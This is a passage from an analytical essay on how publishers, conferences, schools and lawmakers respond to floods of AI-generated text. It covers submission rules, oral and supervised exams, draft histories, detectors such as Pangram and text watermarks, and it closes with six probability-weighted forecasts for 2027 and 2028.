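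Limiting the time for submissions isn't enough either. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* reports 2,800 stories submitted in a two-week window and cites AI as a big reason. Other publishers have stopped accepting work from writers they don't know. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes a shift towards trusted channels, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that outlets wanting only human work will have to rely on authors they trust.

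Amazon chose a much milder limit. In September 2023 it capped each account on its self-publishing service at three new titles a day, and said the cap would affect very few publishers, who could ask for an exception. An account can still publish almost 1,100 books a year. At the token price assumed earlier for spam, a model can write a 50,000-word book for about three cents, so a mass producer's main problem is getting enough accounts. The cap is so high that it shuts out almost nobody and probably doesn't stop much AI text.

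The free software project curl instead ended its rewards for reports of security flaws on 31 January 2026, after paying them since April 2019. In earlier years more than 15% of the reports had described real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, and each false one still took a volunteer's time. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, called the change an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". It also takes income from honest researchers who live on such rewards, though Stenberg hoped the best would keep reporting. The project moved its reports to another website at the same time, which *curl security moves again* (2026), on Stenberg's blog, describes as a mistake.

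### Rules about who may submit

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, has long required new authors to find an established author to endorse them. A university email address used to be enough to skip this step. In January 2026 arXiv ended that exception for first-time authors. Three months earlier, its computer science section had stopped taking review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv replied to critics that it had only ever taken such papers at its moderators' discretion. The rule passes the sorting on to journals and conferences, which were already overwhelmed.

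ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on its list of reviewers. It rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers from its own reviewers. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, only one of which could lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. The 20-paper limit could hardly have reduced submissions much, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before. Submissions still rose from 20,000 to 60,000 for ICLR 2027, though they might have risen further without the limits.

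A per-author limit works poorly when the extra papers come from many people who each send one. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main language technology conferences, describes this situation in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). In May 2026, 38% of its roughly 17,000 submissions came from authors for whom it could find no publication record. Most authors whose papers came without a reviewer had submitted only one paper. Email postage had the same weakness against spammers who used a million hijacked computers.

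ACL Rolling Review now requires each submission to have a qualified person who agrees to review other papers and vouches for the submission's quality. One person can support two papers, which means doing up to ten reviews. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. Unlike a limit per author, this keeps the number of papers under review in line with the number of reviewers.

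It also gives an advantage to people who know somebody qualified. When asked why newcomers couldn't have one paper exempted, ACL Rolling Review answered that single papers from newcomers had caused much of the overload. It is widening its definition of a qualified reviewer and plans to match newcomers with mentors. ICLR also acknowledges that its own rule can hold back a junior researcher with several good papers and tempts qualified reviewers to add their names to work they didn't do.

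The best argument for limits is that journals without them can be overwhelmed. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) describes submitting a paper to a journal that returned it unread because it had more submissions than it could handle. Newcomers can also lose out when journals do this, and nobody has told them the rules.

### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027 it expected 1,200 to 1,600, or many more if it did nothing. Its committee worried more about correct papers whose authors didn't understand them than about false ones. AI had made it much easier to solve an open problem without knowing why anyone cared about it, and a talk by someone who doesn't know that is useless to the audience.

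STOC therefore changed several rules. Each author can appear on at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so a bad one can damage a reputation. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they say how. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it on camera. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk.

In November, STOC publicly listed 1,665 papers, more than twice as many as in either previous year. The number under review may be smaller, because the list predates the 16 November video deadline and papers without a video count as withdrawn. STOC grew faster than two other theory conferences, which had grown by 50% and 66%. Its rules clearly didn't keep the list short, but the comparison doesn't show that they failed, because STOC's deadline was later and AI had improved in the meantime.

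The video may still be the most promising of the measures, because it takes honest authors less work than the people it is meant to stop. Someone who spent a year on a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who got it from a model overnight has to learn it first. Computing puzzles for email never had this advantage. But checking the videos is slow, and reviewers don't have to watch them. If the average video lasts 25 minutes, 1,665 of them would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

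In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow supports much of this but says the limit of five could hurt students whose adviser is on many papers, and the videos could hurt people who aren't native speakers of English. STOC says that the videos' production quality won't count and that the paper matters most, but its instructions also let reviewers reject a paper solely for a poor talk. Authors without institutional ties faced another obstacle, because the STOC call for papers required them to post their work on arXiv. Any who couldn't find an endorser would have had to ask the chair for an exception.

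From January 2027, the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) will require some authors to pass an automated interview, called greCAPTCHA, before their submissions get a full review. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains the plan. A TMLR editor had invited ten papers' authors to discuss their work, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about it, according to the journal's summary. These papers were already heading for rejection, so the result is weak evidence about authors in general. Like the CAPTCHA puzzles it is named after, greCAPTCHA will have to stay ahead of AI that could help with the answers.

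### Supervised and spoken exams

Schools can ask for the same kind of proof, and they have a strong reason to. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised online exams at the University of Reading under invented students' names. Markers missed 94% of the AI-written answers and, on average, graded them higher than real students' answers.

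Many teachers have gone back to supervised, in-person exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen about 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley. ACCA, an international accounting body, introduced online exams during the pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that nearly all candidates would have to come to a test centre again from March 2026, because cheating methods were outpacing its safeguards.

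A supervised exam makes detection mostly unnecessary, but it can't test whether a student can research and revise a long essay, because two hours is too short. Timed handwriting is also harder for many disabled students, and some people can't afford the journey to a distant test centre. Universities usually offer extra time, separate rooms and computers without internet access, but these help only students who know to ask and can document their disability. ACCA kept online exams for exceptional circumstances.

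Students can write an essay at home and then defend it in an oral exam. The main drawback is the examiner's time, since examining 300 students for 25 minutes each would take 125 hours. Panos Ipeirotis of New York University had an AI voice system examine 36 students at the end of 2025, for about $15 in total. About 70% of the students who answered a survey agreed that the exam tested their real understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam. Anxious students, and those who stammer or are still learning the language, may know far more than they manage to say, though a human examiner can at least notice and slow down.

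### Draft histories and keystroke records

An easier way to check an essay is to keep a record of how it was written. Word processors can save earlier versions, and some programs record every keystroke and mark what the writer pasted in. This record can clear a student wrongly accused of using AI by showing, for example, three weeks of abandoned drafts.

The weakness is that a person can type out an AI's answer by hand. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Scott Crossley and colleagues found that software could tell people composing an essay from people copying one with about 99% accuracy. Writers stop to think and go back to change things, which copyists seldom do. But the copyists in the study, like the people paid a dollar apiece for fake hotel reviews, had no reason to hide what they were doing.

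Results are very different when somebody tries to deceive the software. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026), David Condrey tested five classifiers that judge typing rhythm, and at least 99.8% of the deceptive records passed as genuine. Typing rhythm is only one part of a record, and a convincing history of drafts takes more work to invent. But AI can help with that too, and no comparable figure exists for how often invented draft histories pass.

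These records also let teachers see every sentence a student deleted. Students who dictate, draft on paper or use assistive software can leave a history that looks as if they pasted in the text. Teachers who favour records reply that students can choose to keep one to protect themselves, but that choice becomes less voluntary once a school treats a missing history as suspicious.

### Institutions that still use detectors

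NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, combined a detector with draft histories in 2026. Its track for position papers allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and required authors to declare how they had used it. The chairs ran 969 submissions through Pangram's detector, which had produced very few false positives in earlier tests. The detector classified 28% of the submissions as entirely AI-generated.

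To turn these results into decisions, the chairs scored each paper by the share of its passages that Pangram flagged (NeurIPS, 2026). They used passages of about 100 words instead of Pangram's usual 250 to 350 words, which can contain both human and AI writing. This made the test more lenient, and only seven of the ten papers that ChatGPT had written for comparison scored 90% or more.

| Share of passages flagged | Further grounds | Papers | Outcome |
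|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several papers as sole author with at least one above 80% | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

Authors normally couldn't appeal the 178 rejections. For the other 123 papers, they had until 15 June to submit a version from before they used AI, one from just after, and the final text, with an analysis showing that AI hadn't added any new substance. The published policy had asked for a declaration but hadn't told authors to keep old versions, so an author who had followed the rules but saved over each draft could still lose the case.

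With its normal passages, Pangram scored all 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, below 50%. The chairs also had AI edit ten short human passages in various ways, and Pangram flagged none after light editing. Few of the rejected papers are therefore likely to be purely human work. A mistaken rejection is more likely for authors who had their own ideas but left much of the wording to AI. The chairs listed translation and heavy copy-editing as "borderline permissible", and a researcher who drafts in Korean may need both. The chairs argued that reviewers can't tell careful use from careless use, and that authors who rely heavily on AI should have to prove they used it carefully.

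Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, says that people check all suspected cases by hand, and calls it bad practice to reject a paper purely because of a detector. NeurIPS did more checking than most before it set its thresholds, but the first group of 77 papers could be rejected on the detector score alone.

A wrong accusation does more harm at a university, where it can delay a degree. ABC News reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Some students waited months for a decision, and investigators asked students to prove their innocence with notes and browsing histories. The university disputed the total and said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals, including every case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. It stopped using that detector in March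 2025.

In 2026 FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text but allowed disclosed help with grammar and fluency. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility. The new policy no longer shuts out people who need help with English, and it gives honest authors less reason to hide their AI use. But disclosures are easy to fake. At NeurIPS, the 22 papers in the table's third row came from authors who had denied using AI or declared nothing, although Pangram flagged at least half of each paper as AI-written.

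## Forecasts about detectors and watermarks, tested against the record

A university that buys a detector or returns to in-person exams is betting on how well detection will work in a few years. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have all made forecasts about this, and the earlier contests over spam, bots and fake reviews help us judge which are credible. But AI text differs from all three, and only some of the differences help those trying to detect it.

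### How AI text differs from the older cases

Hardly anyone wants more spam, but many readers don't mind AI text, and EU law partly reflects this. Besides requiring AI companies to mark their output, the AI Act makes publishers disclose some AI-written text. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that this duty generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. It doesn't apply if someone legally responsible for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text, so the law accepts identity binding in place of a label. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) points out that a newspaper can therefore print an entirely AI-written article without a label as long as a named person signs it off.

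This makes detection less important for gatekeepers who mainly care about quality, such as search engines. It makes detection harder for those who need to know who wrote a text, because so much AI use is legitimate help with a person's own draft. EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* reports that Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, said such mixed writing is the hardest kind for the company's detector.

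Spam filters learn from people who report spam, but AI detectors can't learn this way from an AI-written essay that a teacher takes for genuine. Detector makers can, however, generate as much AI text as they like, while mail providers such as Hotmail couldn't obtain future spam in advance. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how Pangram has a model write a new text on the same topic as each human one, and also has models edit parts of the human texts.

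A school or journal often has only the text, which makes detection harder. Information about the sender greatly improved the spam filter of 1998, and on Yelp, reviewers' behaviour was far better evidence than their wording. An institution that receives many texts at once is better off, because texts from the same model resemble one another. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit forbidden AI use. The words "sincerely apologize" would have meant nothing in a single reply, but they appeared in an unusually large share of the replies, which suggested that students had used AI for the apology too.

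Falsely accusing a student does more harm than sending a newsletter to the spam folder. Suppose a university considers one false accusation as bad as 1,000 missed cases. By the rule used earlier for spam filters, it should accuse a student only if the probability of AI writing is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. If 10% of essays are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them, its false-positive rate can be at most 1 in 10,000 to meet that threshold. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, the university would have to test the detector on about 30,000 human-written essays and get no false flags. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents, which shows only that its false-positive rate on such documents is probably below about 3 in 10,000.

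Evading a detector can also be worth much more than getting a spam message through. The Storm pharmacy earned less than a thousandth of a cent per message, so its owners couldn't have spent even a cent disguising each one. A student who needs a thesis to graduate can spend days on it. But the student usually gets one attempt and risks punishment, while a spammer learns from millions of attempts and loses almost nothing when one fails.

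Most people get their AI text from a few companies, much as three banks handled most payments for spam-advertised goods. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reports a survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which 50% of consumers used ChatGPT, around 40% used Gemini and roughly 10% used Claude. Watermarks from these companies could therefore cover a large share of casual use. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it beyond the companies' control, and the download takes much less time than the days or weeks a seller needed to replace a lost bank account.

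### Schneier and Sanders: no lasting victory for detectors

In February 2026 Schneier and Sanders wrote that defensive AI "will never achieve supremacy", and that no editor or technology was likely to remain able to distinguish human writing from machine writing. They described a contest in which both sides use the same technology, and noted that capable models can run on a laptop. They expected publishers who want only human work to rely instead on authors they trust.

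CAPTCHAs support this forecast, because better image recognition was available to everyone and helped attackers more than websites. Email supports only half of it. Spam filters never achieved supremacy either, and providers still have to retrain them, but email shows that a defender can do well enough for years without winning. In 2015, Google said that less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox was spam.

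The forecast about trust has held up fairly well. For example, ACL Rolling Review now asks for a qualified person to vouch for every paper. But Clarkesworld, the essay's main example, still reads stories from strangers, though Schneier and Sanders warned that nobody knew how long its screening would work. The forecast about technology looks weaker than it did in February. In tests by Desai and colleagues, general-purpose models improved from 55% accuracy in 2024 to 94% in late 2026. But Schneier and Sanders gave no date for this forecast, so a few good results can't refute it.

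### Jabarian and Imas: a continuing contest with audits

Jabarian and Imas expected detectors, language models, humanisers and users to keep adapting to one another, so that any published error rate would go out of date. Two cases support this. Some of Hotmail's new filtering techniques stopped working within a week of release. Pangram, the detector that did best in Jabarian and Imas's study, recognised only about a third of GPT-5.4's abstracts in spring 2026 and then improved after an update. Of these forecasts, this one has the best record so far, although it was also one of the safest to make.

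They called for regular public audits so that institutions could reset their thresholds before abuse became widespread. This has only partly happened. Several teams tested detectors in 2026, but each chose its own texts and definition of AI writing, so an institution can't easily compare this year's results with last year's. The monthly leaderboards rank humanisers rather than detectors.

An audit would also have to cover many kinds of writing. In the 2025 study, Originality.ai's best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. A school that used either threshold could misclassify many essays.

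### Feizi and colleagues: detection fails as models improve

The boldest forecast comes from a 2023 impossibility argument by Sadasivan and colleagues in Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland. They expected AI text to become so similar to human text that even the best possible detector would do little better than chance.

CAPTCHAs are the closest precedent, because they also relied on a gap between people and machines, and the gap closed. But a machine passes a CAPTCHA once it is capable enough, while a detector looks for differences in style, which can remain even when a model writes better than most people.

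The evidence since 2023 is against convergence, at least for ordinary chatbot text. The test by Desai and colleagues implies a total variation distance of about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. Ren and colleagues separated human and AI text almost perfectly in all their experiments, even with single sentences, as long as they trained the detector on the right kind of text.

Yet detectors still fail. Ren and colleagues say this is because an evader can adapt to a released detector before its next update. Pangram missed most of the abstracts that Ren's team had tuned to evade it, even though those abstracts were still distinguishable from human writing. Spam filters had the same problem, and providers reduced it by retraining them often and by using information beyond the message itself.

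Feizi's group could therefore be right that determined evaders will usually win but wrong about why. The reason matters because frequent updates help a detector against evaders who adapt to it, but no update could help if AI and human writing became identical.

Deliberate imitation may bring AI and human writing closer together. Ren and colleagues cite a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who gave models extra training to match one author's style. Pangram caught about 3% of the resulting text. In Epoch AI's test, it caught 90% of the imitations, which came from leading general-purpose models. The difference might shrink if Pangram trained on text from models with the extra training. Ren and colleagues regard convergence as an open question.

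### Detector makers: near-perfect accuracy

Pangram's home page, *AI Detector*, advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy". That figure means little without a base rate, because if one text in 1,000 is AI-written, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Separate false-positive and false-negative rates are more useful, and Ronacher quotes the company's figures of 0.0041% and 0.34%.

Such figures hold only if the texts people submit resemble the ones in the company's tests. In fake-review research, a classifier that was almost 90% accurate on commissioned hotel reviews did far worse on Yelp, where the writers had a reason to be convincing.

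Pangram's low false-positive rate has held up well in outside testing. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes one test that followed a *Pan African Review* article arguing that detectors are biased against African writers. A blogger called Cremieux ran 150 of the magazine's articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The share of articles flagged rose in 2024, then rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. A bias against the magazine's style should have shown up in the older articles too, so growing AI use is a better explanation. With only 150 articles, though, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2%.

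The claimed false-positive rate of 0.0041% is about one in 24,000, and confirming it would take more than 70,000 human texts without an error. The exact rate matters when many people use a detector, and Pangram's now works inside Gmail and the publishing site Substack. If readers checked a million human-written texts, the claimed rate would produce 41 false flags, but the test on 9,687 documents does not rule out about 300.

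The claimed false-negative rate has held up much worse than the claimed false-positive rate. Before its update, Pangram missed two-thirds of GPT-5.4's abstracts. It also missed a tenth of Epoch AI's imitations and nearly all the humanised text in the study by Karr and colleagues. Most of the difference is probably because AI models and their users change in response to detectors, while pre-ChatGPT writing doesn't.

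Neither rate is enough to decide what to do about a particular text. In October 2026 an article in *The Atlantic* accused the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing of generating the winning story with AI, and the winner responded publicly. *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), a newsletter article prompted by the dispute, discusses what accuracy claims mean for a tool's output on a particular text. When a detector rarely flags human writing, a flag is strong evidence that AI contributed to the wording, but much weaker evidence about how it contributed. Ronacher observes that people who use AI as a writing assistant may find their posts labeled 100% AI by Pangram even though the posts don't feel that way to them. A prize jury would need to know how the writer had used AI, and might have to ask for drafts.

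### Aaronson and the EU: watermarks as the answer

When the last transition period for the EU's marking rule ended on 2 December 2026, a Hungarian news site ran a headline promising an end to trickery with AI (Gábor, 2026, *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*). Byrne reported that Aaronson welcomed the law but regretted the lack of detection tools for the public. The hope behind the law is that most AI text will carry evidence of its origin if the big providers mark their text by default.

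Email authentication is an encouraging precedent, because a few large companies got bulk senders around the world to adopt it within about 15 months. But honest companies want their mail to carry a valid signature, since mail without one looks suspicious and may not arrive. Students who have used AI against the rules have the opposite incentive, because an essay without a watermark looks as if a person wrote it.

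Any mail server can check a DKIM signature, but few people can check a text watermark. In August 2026 Google told developers that it had no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models, and gave no date for one. Anthropic says it plans to widen access to its detector over time. OpenAI already lets the public check images and audio (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), but not text.

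Companies keep watermark detectors private partly because a public one could help people remove or forge watermarks. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much it would help. They tested removal on 1,000 watermarked answers, averaging about 360 tokens, and forgery on 1,000 human-written answers. They set the detector to flag one in 1,000 unwatermarked texts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, as a range across four versions of the watermark.

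| Attempt | No access to a detector | Detector answers yes or no | Detector scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a mark by rewording the text | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removing a mark by changing 10% of the words | 2–34% | 2–40% | 16–99% |
| Forging a mark by rewording a human text | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forging a mark by changing 10% of the words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1–56% |

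A public watermark detector that answers only yes or no would do little extra harm, because rewording already removes the watermark most of the time. Publishing a score for every token would be far riskier, since people could then put a watermark on someone else's writing. Milis and colleagues suggest using two keys and publishing only one. Tampering with a text using the public detector changes the public key's signal more than the private key's, and the provider can often spot the mismatch. The main tests used a small downloadable model, so a commercial system might give different results. Some of the researchers work at Meta, which has signed the EU's code on marking.

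Even with public access, a mark wouldn't show whether Claude wrote a text, since Claude can also mark text it has only tidied or translated. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) warns about this for press releases. Nemecek and colleagues are concerned about missing marks. A provider has good reason to switch marking off where the model has little choice of words, as in much computer code, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Nemecek and colleagues recommend that providers disclose such settings and release marked and unmarked answers for comparison. They think marking could become an "empty compliance ritual" without outside checks.

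### OpenAI and others: watermarks are too easy to remove

Rijo reports that when OpenAI introduced its own watermark, it warned that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee "reliable detection in everyday use". Goedecke had already made a stronger forecast in the title of a July 2026 piece, *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. Both OpenAI and Goedecke expect ordinary rewriting to defeat the mark.

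The evidence supports them on this point. OpenAI's own tests found that moderate editing hid most marks in short passages, and the first row of the table above shows how often rewording works without help from a detector. OpenAI had a commercial reason to lower expectations of a feature that many users dislike, but researchers at other institutions have had similar results.

Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but says it's arguable whether the rewritten text is still AI-generated. That answer may satisfy a publisher who wants to know where the words came from, but a teacher still won't know whether the student did the thinking.

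A mark that is easy to remove can still be useful. CAPTCHAs deter abuse when passing one costs more than it earns, even though they don't stop anyone willing to pay. MIDiA Research similarly argues that watermarks add effort to something that used to take none. A student who pastes in an answer an hour before the deadline may not bother to remove the mark.

Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that if people treat watermark detection as the authoritative test for AI use, technically skilled users will escape suspicion even more easily than they do now. Suppose that 1,000 students at a school hand in AI-written essays, and that 300 of them remove the watermark or use a model without one. If the detector finds 90% of the remaining watermarks, the school catches 630 students and misses 370. About four in five of the students it misses set out to evade detection. Many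 of those it catches may have thought their AI use was allowed. The law is too new for real figures, but email fraudsters who pass every authentication test show that the problem is real.

### Predictions for bulk uses

The six predictions below are inferences from this record, and the probabilities are rough judgements. The first three concern large numbers of texts, where a gatekeeper can tolerate some mistakes.

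1. If detector makers keep retraining, at least one detector will still catch 90% or more of unedited text from the leading chatbots in December 2028, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of human text (85% likely). An independent test that month would refute this if it used at least 1,000 texts of each kind, all over 300 words, and found no detector that good. Such a result would also be good evidence for the convergence that Feizi's group predicted.

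2. If researchers test Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai within a month of each major model release in 2027, at least one detector will catch less than 80% of a new model's unedited text, and an update will bring it back above 90% within six months (65% likely). The prediction fails if tests on three or more new models find no such drop, or if no detector that drops recovers in time. This is the pattern of spam filtering, where methods keep failing but the outcome can stay fairly stable.

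3. If the share of web pages with AI text rises above its August 2026 level of about 24%, Google Search and Amazon's product reviews will still allow AI text at the end of 2028 (90% likely). Both companies care more about whether a text is useful or honest than about who wrote it. A published rule from either one that bans AI text whatever its purpose would refute this.

### Predictions for single high-stakes judgements

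The other three concern cases where one mistake can damage someone's education or career.

4. If anyone can still test texts on the leading detectors, at least one independent study published in 2027 will find a humaniser that gets more than half of its output past the best detector in the study (90% likely). The prediction fails if independent studies test at least five widely used humanisers that year and the best detector catches half or more of every tool's output. As long as it holds, a clean result will be weak evidence that a student didn't use AI.

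5. If the EU keeps its marking rule, at least one of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will let any member of the public check a text for its watermark by 31 December 2027 (60% likely). Public tools for images already exist, and the results from Milis and colleagues weaken the case against a simple yes-or-no answer. The prediction fails if all three companies still require people to apply for access on that date.

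6. If AI can still answer their exam questions, professional bodies that have brought candidates back to test centres will keep them there, because supervision works without a detector and produces few disputes about authorship. ACCA, which made this change in March 2026, will not reopen remote exams to most of its candidates before the end of 2028 (85% likely). An announcement that it is doing so would refute this, unless ACCA had first replaced its written questions with a spoken exam or some other task that AI can't do for the candidate.
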